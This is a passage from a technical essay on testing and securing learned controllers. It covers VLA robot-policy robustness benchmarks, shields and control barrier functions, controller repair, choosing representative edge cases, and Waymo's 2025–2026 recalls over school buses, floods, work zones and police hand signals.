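A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, helped considerably. When the main viewpoint changed, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

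Moving the objects hurt performance more in LIBERO-PRO. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, with 50 attempts per task. Policies that scored above 90% on the standard tasks mostly failed once the objects had moved. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. In a separate test of distance, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 when an object moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and for π0.5 at around 0.4. The arms often reached for the object's original position, even when the object was missing altogether.

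### Do the policies follow their instructions?

Several experiments suggest that instructions have little effect on what some policies do. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models usually still fetched the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and observed nearly the same movements.

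The later *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, with 22 kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its normal success rate when the instruction was rephrased or garbled, but only 0.4% when it contained distracting extra text. A policy that ignored language entirely would have performed about the same in both cases. This study and the earlier one may have used different versions of the model, but the text probably does affect the policy, though not reliably through its meaning.

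### 93,800 trials

*LIBERO-MOR* is the largest of the three tests. Chen and colleagues ran each disturbance at three strengths on 40 tasks, with five random seeds, which makes 13,200 runs per policy. Another 200 undisturbed runs per policy bring the total for seven policies to 93,800.

The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances, but in only 40% to 63% with them. Success without disturbances was a poor predictor of success with them. Two policies that both scored 95% without disturbances differed by nearly eight points when disturbances were included.

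The drop in success depended on which part of the control loop was disturbed. On average, the policies kept 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view, 39% when the reported position of the gripper was noisy, 48% when their actions took effect late, and 70% when commands were dropped. Dropped commands did less harm than delayed ones, probably because the next observation shows the effect of a missing command, so the policy can correct it, whereas under a constant delay every correction also arrives late.

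Some failures appeared suddenly as the disturbance grew. OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 29% with medium blur, and 2% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three strengths.

In a long task, a small change in the reliability of each step can cause a large change in the success rate. Runs in *LIBERO-MOR* lasted up to 220 steps. If each step of a 220-step run had the same independent chance of a fatal mistake, a 95% success rate would correspond to one such mistake in about 4,300 steps, and a 50% success rate to one in about 320. Real mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal, but the calculation shows how reliable each step has to be.

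Policies have also improved. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.2% on the original LIBERO tasks, which leaves little room for progress, and some policies from 2026 reportedly reach about 80% on LIBERO-Plus. An average of 80% can still hide a serious weakness. If the seven kinds of change had equal weight, a policy that scored 95% on five of them and 42.5% on the other two would average 80%. The actual weights are unequal because LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once and averages over all of them, so the categories with the most variants count most (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboSeed*). What a score shows also depends on whether the policy has trained on similar changes. Ma and colleagues tested a policy trained only for the original tasks, which is a stricter check of how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

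### A failed task is not always an unsafe act

These tests measure task completion, not harm. An arm fails if it stops 10 cm short of a bottle or, in *LIBERO-MOR*, if it needs more than 220 steps, even though neither failure injures anyone. An arm that knocks over a glass on the way still succeeds if it then puts the bottle in the basket.

The success rates therefore do not translate into accident rates. A policy that stopped whenever the camera's view was blocked could be safer but score worse. Reaching for an absent object is harmless in an empty simulated kitchen but could be dangerous if a person's hand is in the way. To measure safety, a test has to define harmful events and record them separately from task success.

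### How a shield works

Once someone has stated what counts as harmful, a separate component, called a shield, can check the controller's actions before they take effect. It can do this without information about how the controller works. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part shield for a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles.

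**The safe set** contains the states from which the vehicle can still avoid a collision. For each obstacle, Stolz and colleagues require

h = distance to the obstacle − m·v²/(2F) ≥ 0

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The second term is the braking distance. For the car in the braking example, which can slow down by 8 m/s every second, h is the distance minus v²/16. At 20 m/s and 34 m from the obstacle, h = 34 − 25 = 9, so the car is still in the safe set.

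The check predicts the next state under the controller's proposed action. If the car continues for half a second, it will be 24 m away and still need 25 m, so h will be −1 and the shield rejects the action.

The replacement is the safe action closest to the rejected one. Here, decelerating at about 0.73 m/s² for half a second would leave h at exactly zero. The car would then have to brake as hard as it can from the next step on.

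To avoid such last-moment stops, many shields also limit how fast h may shrink. Stolz and colleagues require the next value of h to be at least (1 − γ) times the current one, with γ between 0 and 1. A function h used this way is called a control barrier function. With γ = 0.5, the car in the example would have to immediately brake at about 4.2 m/s².

The method works only if, from every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the vehicle inside the set. In this example, full braking always does. If the car is already outside the set, a shield can't prevent a collision. For example, if an obstacle suddenly appears 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, h is −5 and every available action ends in a collision.

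### What a shield depends on

A shield can allow a collision if its model of the vehicle is wrong. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road and can slow by only 4 m/s every second, but the shield's model still uses 8 m/s. With the obstacle 36 m ahead, the shield lets the car continue for half a second because it calculates that the remaining 26 m will be enough to stop. The car needs 50 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

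Stolz and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. They trained five controllers with a shield, then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force or acceleration and ran each controller 100 times per setting. With the old shield, vehicles collided, mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier. Updating the shield with the new values prevented collisions at every setting. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often, which made the controller worse at its task. Retraining the controller made little difference in most settings.

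One proposal is to link the shield to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that a change in one automatically updates the shield. This would help when a manufacturer fits heavier batteries and forgets that the shield depends on mass, but not when a brake has worn and nobody has measured it. The experiment had no collisions, but the shield read the correct values directly from the simulator and the simulation had no noise, so the result shows that the method works when the model is right.

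A shield also depends on accurate observations. If small errors in distance and speed make it look safe to continue, a shield that receives the same readings will let the controller continue. If the maximum size of the errors is known, the shield can assume the worst case (a shorter distance and a higher speed than the sensors report), but it will then brake earlier. This does not help if the perception system misses the obstacle completely.

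### Learning the disturbance during operation

When the model is wrong in ways nobody has measured, the shield can try to learn the difference while it operates. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, do this for small flying robots. They write the robot's motion as a known model plus an unknown disturbance, such as wind or a payload, and run three processes at different speeds:

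- Twice a second, a small neural network supplies a new estimate of the disturbance from recent flight data.
- Ten times a second, a second process compares recent predictions with what actually happened and calculates how large the error may be. This technique, conformal prediction, takes the error size that a chosen share of recent errors stayed below.
- A hundred times a second, the controller picks the action closest to the desired one that satisfies the barrier condition for the worst disturbance within those limits.

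When the estimates are poor, the limits are wide and the robot keeps well away from obstacles, but it can fly closer as the estimates improve. Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind.

The guarantee is a probability that depends on the share chosen. In the simulations, Pan and colleagues set it to 60%, so the true disturbance could lie outside the limits 40% of the time. Such an error need not cause a collision, because the robot may have distance to spare or the error may point away from the obstacle. But the 60% applies to a single prediction, and a one-minute flight involves 6,000 control decisions. The proof also assumes that the disturbance changes smoothly, which might not be true in a sudden gust or when a payload is dropped.

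### Repairing a controller after verification

A developer can also correct the controller itself before anyone uses it. Verification tools can follow every possible state of a simple closed-loop system forward in time, and they may find that some states lead to a collision. Deciding which action to change is difficult. When the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 20 m from an obstacle, a crash is already unavoidable, so replacing the last action before the crash wouldn't prevent it. The car needed to start braking at least 5 m earlier.

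Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, work backwards to find it. Their method applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. It proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate forward, step by step, all the states that the system could reach, with some overestimation to be safe.
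2. If the next step could enter an unsafe state, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action there that stays safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Collect the changes needed for all the failures and look for one controller that satisfies them together. Two repairs can conflict by requiring different actions in the same cell, in which case the search goes further back.
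5. Change only those cells, and resume the forward calculation from the earliest step affected.

Any repaired controller the method returns is provably safe within the model, for a fixed number of steps or sometimes for unlimited time. The method can also fail to find a repair, in which case it returns "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues tested the repair method on five controllers for a car that follows another vehicle. It repaired all five and proved each of them safe for unlimited time. When the method was given the states from which failure was unavoidable, the repair took about two seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's actions. Retraining on the failures until a similar controller passed verification changed about 97%. Without being given those states, the repair method took about 19 seconds. A different method, which retrained controllers without that information, produced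 none that was safe in every test run.

Another example from the paper shows why simulation runs without failures do not prove that a controller is safe. A controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without an unsafe event, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. Verification found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the 1,000 runs had almost never visited. Either these cells contained a real but rare danger, or the overestimation in step 1 had produced a false alarm. The proof required the repair either way.

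These proofs depend on the same assumptions as a shield, and a repaired controller must be verified again when the brakes wear or the vehicle changes. In the car-following test, the vehicle in front always drove at constant speed, so the proof does not cover hard braking by that vehicle. The highway controllers that Prebet and colleagues tested crashed mostly when the car in front braked hard. The method has so far worked on systems described by a few numbers. The car-following task has two, distance and relative speed, while the robot-arm policies in LIBERO choose actions from whole camera images.

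## What makes an edge case representative

A developer who tests, repairs or retrains a controller has to choose which situations to work on. No set of tests can include every situation, so each situation tested has to stand for many others. Engineers call such a case representative, and they can mean at least four things by it.

### Representative of what?

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 simulated tests of the braking controller at 20 m/s and must choose the obstacle's distance in each.

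The test distances could appear as often as they do in real driving. If the road is clear for more than 100 m during 99% of driving at this speed, about 990 of the 1,000 tests will only require the controller to keep going. This sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the controller fails in ordinary use, but it contains very few emergencies.

A case can also represent others that fail for the same reason. For the perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing, a person in a yellow raincoat can represent road workers and cyclists in yellow, because the same new training examples should help with all of them. But engineers usually infer the cause from a failure, and they can get it wrong. If reflective strips on the clothing had caused the trouble, pictures of plain yellow raincoats would not have helped.

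Tests at 34 m and 36 m represent the correct decision boundary, because the car should brake at one distance and continue at the other. Such cases are very informative. In the earlier example, a single recording at 34 m corrected the learned boundary. The controller's learned boundary may lie elsewhere, and cases near it show where a small change in input changes the action.

Finally, the developer could spread the tests evenly over the operational design domain. Placing the obstacle at 5 m intervals from 5 m to 200 m gives 40 distances, and the 25 tests at each distance could vary the weather and road surface.

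These choices lead to different tests. For example, the faulty controller brakes at 20.0 m and 20.6 m but continues at 20.3 m. A natural sample would rarely include an obstacle that close. Tests around the correct boundary would stay between about 30 m and 40 m. The evenly spaced tests would include 20 m and 25 m, and the controller would pass both. A search for every place where the controller's action changes could find the fault, but it would also find many harmless changes.

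Training involves a similar conflict. Suppose a blurred image is ten times as likely in an emergency as in ordinary driving. If one moment in 100,000 is an emergency, a blurred image has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing one. If emergencies fill half of the training data, a controller that learns how common they are from that data will estimate the chance at 91% and brake hard for many shadows. Braking at a 1 in 10,000 chance makes sense only if a missed emergency is at least 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. So a developer who adds boundary cases to the training data must also decide how much each kind of error matters.

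### Importance weights

Importance weights, which can correct the gradients in training, also let a tester use rare cases often and still estimate the natural failure rate. The tester multiplies each result by

w = natural probability of the case / probability with which the test produced it

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one natural drive in a million, and a simulator generates this case in one drive in 100. The weight is

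w = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

In 10,000 simulated drives the case appears 100 times, and the controller fails 20 times. Each failure counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimated natural failure rate is

(20 × 0.0001) / 10,000 = 0.0000002

or 2 in 10 million drives. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since the case occurs once in a million drives and the controller fails in 20% of them. Seeing 20 such failures at their natural frequency would take about 100 million drives.

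With 20 failures in 100 appearances, the 95% confidence interval for the failure share runs from about 13% to 29%, which gives 1.3 to 2.9 failures in 10 million drives. This interval assumes that the natural frequency is known, but it is often the least certain number in the calculation. The developer sets the probability in the simulator but has to estimate the natural one from recordings that may contain no examples. If the child actually runs out once in 100,000 drives instead of once in a million, the true failure rate is ten times higher, and more simulation would not reveal the error.

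The estimate of 2 in 10 million also covers only this one case. The other 9,900 simulated drives each have a weight of about 1.01. Even if the controller completed all of them without failing, the rule of three would still allow about 3 failures in 10,000 ordinary drives, which is 1,500 times the estimate for the child. A simulator that never produces a flooded road also leaves floods out of the total.

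Weights can become extreme when the simulator changes many steps of each drive. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 0.1% of seconds in natural traffic, independently each second, and the simulator raises this to 10%. Each second with hard braking multiplies the weight by 0.01, and each second without it by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. A one-minute drive with no hard braking then has a weight of 1.11⁶⁰ ≈ 524. About 94% of natural drives have no hard braking, but only 0.18% of simulated drives do. In a test of 10,000 drives, about 18 would therefore represent nearly all ordinary traffic, and a single failure among them could dominate the result. A better simulator raises the probability of braking only in the few seconds when it could matter.

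### Measures of criticality

Engineers find the dangerous moments in a large set of recordings using measures of criticality, which estimate how close a situation is to harm. The best known is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Another is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision, which is v²/(2d) for a car moving at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance d.

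| Situation | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s, stationary obstacle 34 m ahead | 1.7 s | 5.9 m/s² |
| 5 m/s, stationary obstacle 8.5 m ahead | 1.7 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 20 m/s, 2 m behind a car at the same speed | None | 0 |

The situations in the top two rows have the same time to collision, although one calls for hard braking and the other for a gentle stop. In the bottom row, the cars would collide after three-quarters of a second if the one in front braked at 8 m/s² and the one behind did the same half a second later, even though the situation looks perfectly safe by both measures.

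Hard cases that a good controller could still survive are more informative than unavoidable crashes, even when the crashes score higher. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s would need to decelerate at 40 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 5 m ahead. No ordinary car can do this, so a crash there can't be used to judge the controller's choice at that moment. Many of the hard but survivable cases lie near the correct decision boundary.

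These measures also apply only when there is something the car could hit. Time to collision is undefined when a car drives past a stopped school bus and no child steps out, or when it enters an empty closed lane. A search for short times to collision would therefore miss many violations of the kind that led to Waymo's recalls.

### Measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of the operational design domain that the tests have reached. Suppose a developer describes the domain by ten conditions, such as weather and road type, each with five possible values. These give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testers who cannot run them all often require every pair of values from different conditions to occur together in at least one test. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 25 tests,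 and usually more in practice.

Covering every combination of four values takes at least 625 tests. The extra tests matter when a failure depends on four conditions at once. One such failure is a crash discussed below, in which a police officer had stopped the car, passing traffic hid the officer, and another vehicle came out from behind an obstruction.

Full coverage only means that the tests reached everything on someone's list. If nobody thought to list "officer briefly hidden", a test set can score 100% without including it. One way to estimate how much the list lacks is to count the kinds of situation that have turned up exactly once. By a formula from Alan Turing and I. J. Good,

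chance that the next drive brings a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of drives

If 10,000 drives include 50 kinds of situation that each appeared once, about one future drive in 200 will include a new kind of situation. This estimate depends on how finely the developer divides situations into kinds. It holds only for more driving under the same conditions, so drives in Phoenix can't be used to estimate how many new situations would arise in Boston.

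### ISO 21448 and ISO 34502

Two international standards, both from 2022, combine these ideas. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera or the designers overlooked a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are in use.

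The standard requires developers to look for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off hazardous behaviour. This is the shared-cause idea of representativeness. Natural frequency comes in through the acceptance criterion, which limits how much risk may remain. The standard leaves the number to the developer. One way to apply a limit on harm is to split the rate into factors:

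rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(someone is in danger) × P(nobody averts it) × P(the result is serious)

Suppose a child steps into the car's path in one of every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus, a tenth of those cases end in a collision, and half of the collisions cause serious injury. One in every 20,000 illegal passes would then cause a serious injury. A few dozen passes without a collision would be almost no evidence that the behaviour is acceptable.

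ISO 34502 describes how to test automated driving on limited-access highways. It groups sources of danger into perception (such as rain on a sensor), traffic (such as a car cutting in), and vehicle control (such as a side wind). The tests cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and the benchmark is whether a competent and careful human driver could have prevented a collision.

Foreseeability depends mostly on how often a case occurs, while preventability is judged by what a human driver could avoid. A driver model in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². From 20 m/s, such a driver needs at least 41 m to stop, while the braking controller in the earlier example needs 35 m. If an obstacle appeared 38 m ahead, a test based on that driver would classify a crash as unpreventable even though the controller could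 have avoided it.

### School buses

Waymo's recalls make it possible to compare these ideas with what happened on the road. Its cars have had few serious crashes, and most of the behaviour covered by these recalls caused no crash. American companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars and can usually carry out a recall by updating their software.

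In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA, the car came from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case". It may have been rare for a single car, but the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

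In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault that its engineers identified in October. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing. The software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, and as a result it sometimes classified the car as an obstruction and moved it on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

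The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) gives a total of 23 by late January. In one of the later cases, the 12 January incident that Koopman describes, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, adds that the weather was clear and that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and another followed the Waymo car past it.

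The November update stopped the car from prioritising traffic flow over an active school bus, but it could not be relied on when the car, or the person advising it, misread the bus's signals. Signal recognition is therefore the variation that the fix most clearly missed. The January incident is representative of the earlier ones in the type of situation, but it had a different cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

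The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the fix than it may seem, because Waymo had used the faulty release widely for only about two months before finishing the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. A fair comparison would divide the number of incidents in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. But the later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem. A district police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

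Waymo's cars encounter enough school buses to measure an average failure rate. Blad reports that the company's chief safety officer said in January that the cars safely navigated thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, three weeks without a violation would put the average failure rate below 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence. Even with an average that low, the cars could still fail repeatedly at one angle or with one pattern of lights. In December Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses, and the company's statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* mentions "various light patterns and conditions". So Waymo apparently thought its cars could get better at recognising the signals.

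### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

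The car had detected the water but slowed down when it should have stopped, so more pictures of floods might not have prevented the error. Whether a car should slow down or stop depends largely on how deep the water is, and muddy water 10 cm deep can look the same as water 60 cm deep.

As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted the operational design domain, using weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on predicting where the water will be. It also removes floods from the conditions the cars are supposed to handle, so a coverage score could rise without any improvement in the controller.

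CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The interim remedy covered only faster roads. If the flooded streets were slower roads, the remedy did not cover them, and if they were faster roads, the weather controls and maps had failed to identify the danger in time.

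### Freeway work zones

When Waymo opened freeway service to the public in late 2025, one of its engineering directors told Baron that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. So the company knew about this kind of hazard before its cars began entering closed lanes. The table lists the incidents in 2026. The first 13 are from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the rest are from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the November filing.

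| Date | Incidents | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed-lane incidents |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. In May, the cars entered work zones in a different way, by driving between the cones. In the filing, Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the work zone, or both. The April measures missed this variation, in which a car meets a closure on the freeway itself without passing a closed ramp.

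The June update addressed both explanations. It improved the recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November three cars entered a work zone on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol incident was clearly a variation, because the closure consisted of moving police cars, which had no fixed place on a map and did not look like roadworks. The Route 101 incident is harder to explain because the June update was meant specifically for work zones. Public accounts do not describe the layout, signs or lighting, any of which might have differed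 from the cases in May.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for the company in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service. CBS News reports that the department pointed out that the latest incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other cities.

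Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo said the problem arose in unusual circumstances. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it moves into more complex settings.

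The number of incidents overstates how many different situations Waymo has to learn from. The 13 entries in April and May happened on three dates, seven on a single day. All the cars run similar software, so if one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it will probably do the same. A developer who added all 13 recordings to a test set might gain only a few distinct cases. Determining whether the June update reduced the rate of entries would also require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after it.

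### Hand signals

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car news site AutoSpies. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began releasing an update for this problem in mid-September, and it reached the whole fleet on 6 November.

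The recall followed the first publicly described failure, so there is no earlier fix to judge. The original software responded badly when the car briefly lost sight of the officer. Tests in which the officer stayed visible could not have revealed this, however many uniforms, gestures and weather conditions they included. A junction with a hidden officer can look the same as one without an officer, so the right action depends on what the car saw a few seconds earlier.

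This also affects how a tester should measure distance to the decision boundary. The current camera image might be far from any image in which the car should stop, while the sequence of images differs from a safe one only because a lorry passes for two seconds. Waymo could test whether the update works beyond the original crash by varying how long the officer stays hidden, or by having a second officer take over while the first is hidden. Neither Waymo nor the press has published results for such tests.

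### Shared causes and scarce data

In each of these recalls, a car kept moving, or set off again, when it should have waited, although a developer measuring coverage of the operational design domain would put school buses, floods, work zones and police officers in separate categories. Waymo attributes the school bus failures to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing other vehicles, and says that its cars may have given too much priority to other hazards in the work zones. If the same kind of misjudgement also affected the cars that met the flood and the police officer, tests that set a reason to move against a reason to wait would represent all four cases better than a longer list of hazards would. The public evidence is too limited to confirm this, particularly for floods and hand signals.

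Waymo's filings suggest several different causes for these failures and do not establish that scarce training data was behind all of them. In the reports on school buses, floods and the first group of work zones, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so the causes have to be inferred from the rest of the reports. The school bus fault appeared after a software change, in a fleet that met thousands of school buses a week. In the flood, the car detected the hazard but did too little about it. The failure to recognise work zones fits scarce data best, although a poor sensor view or a badly chosen threshold could have the same effect.

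The filings also do not explain which of these decisions came from a trained network and which from rules that engineers wrote. If a written rule made the car clear the way for buses, training on more recordings would not have changed that. Waymo could test how much scarce data mattered by retraining the same network with more examples of closed lanes, changing nothing else, and comparing the two versions on closures that neither had trained on. The June update combined better recognition with new priorities, lower speeds and more remote assistance, so even a complete success would not have shown how much the better recognition contributed.

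## How edge cases are found and generated, and whether training on them helps

A developer who wants more examples of closed lanes can search the fleet's recordings, look for moments when the controller's choice differs from the human driver's, or generate new cases in a simulator. Few published comparisons measure how much safer the extra examples make a controller.

### Mining recordings for rare examples

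Mining searches a large pool of unlabelled recordings for examples worth a person's time. In 2022 Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, did this for a Waymo network that detects vehicles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the detector on the 10% of recordings that people have fully labelled.
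2. Run it on the other 90%, and save the numbers the network computes to describe each object it detects.
3. Fit a probability model to these descriptions. An object with description x gets the rarity score −log p(x), so an object a thousand times less probable than another scores about 6.9 higher.
4. Send the highest-scoring objects to human labellers, let a stronger offline program label the rest, and retrain.

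Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A distant car that reflects only a few laser pulses is hard to detect, and training on more distant cars would not supply the missing information. A nearby flatbed trailer may be rare but easy to learn once the network has seen a few. One version of their method therefore discards objects that are more than 50 m away or have 200 or fewer lidar points.

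Vehicles longer than 7 m, about 4% of the total, stood in for rare ones. The table gives average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections into a score where 1 is perfect.

| Labels used in training | All vehicles | Vehicles over 7 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% by people | 0.845 | 0.378 |
| 10% by people, the rest by the offline program | 0.902 | 0.419 |
| The same, plus 3% mined for people to label | 0.904 | 0.571 |
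| The same, plus 6% mined | 0.904 | 0.612 |
| 100% by people | 0.895 | 0.602 |

With about 13% of the human labels, the network slightly outperformed the fully labelled version overall and came close to it on large vehicles. The offline program had already achieved nearly all of the overall gain. Mining mainly helped with large vehicles, raising the score from 0.419 to 0.571. Matching the fully labelled version on large vehicles took about 16% of the labels.

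Collecting the detector's mistakes did not help with rare vehicles. Jiang and colleagues tried this with access to the correct answers, choosing objects that the detector got wrong or was unsure about. Without the stronger offline program, this method scored 0.341 on large vehicles, compared with 0.355 for random selection and 0.350 for no extra human labels. Many of the mistakes were probably on hard objects.

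The method can only score objects that the detector finds, so an overturned lorry that the detector misses never reaches a labeller. Some of the objects scored as rarest were labelling errors. An object with a high score has an unusual description but may not be dangerous.

Developers can also use written rules to find rare cases in recorded driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public data set of 4,021 difficult driving segments, each about 20 seconds long. A recording qualified if it met the criteria for one of eleven categories, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an animal on the road or a vehicle cutting across the car's path. The rules used automatic labels for objects and their movements, and a multimodal language model searched for particular unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, this process selected 6,888 miles, or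 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original miles.

That is about one mile in 3,100. Police-reported crashes in the United States occur about once in 526,000 miles, so these segments are about 170 times as common. They should involve difficult decisions much more often than ordinary recordings do, but most are probably not near-crashes.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a person drives while the controller runs on the same sensor data without controlling the car. The car compares the controller's choice with the driver's and saves a recording if they differ by more than some threshold. Tesla proposed the idea. Liu and Feng cite a patent application for it but add that "no details are given in the literature". Outsiders therefore cannot judge the threshold, the number of recordings saved or the share that turn out to be useful.

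A fleet that saves a recording whenever the controller disagrees with the driver may collect mostly harmless cases. Suppose a million cars each drive 30 miles a day and the controller disagrees with the driver once every 100 miles. The fleet would save 300,000 recordings a day. If one in a thousand involved real danger, 300 would be valuable, and the developer would need a second filter to find them. Many of the others would show a driver changing lanes a moment earlier than the controller would have.

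Shadow mode also misses hazards that neither the driver nor the controller detects. If both would drive past a stopped school bus, their actions match and the car saves no data.

Shadow mode also misses compounding errors, because the driver keeps the car on course. A controller that would move the car 2 cm too far left at every decision never differs from the driver by more than 2 cm, even though these errors would add up if it were driving.

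### Dense reinforcement learning

A tester can train simulated traffic to be dangerous instead of waiting for dangerous situations to arise. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts with recordings of natural driving, which show how often human drivers brake, accelerate or change lanes in each situation. A network then learns when a nearby car should do something dangerous. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the car under test, choosing one of 31 accelerations or a lane change for each car every tenth of a second.

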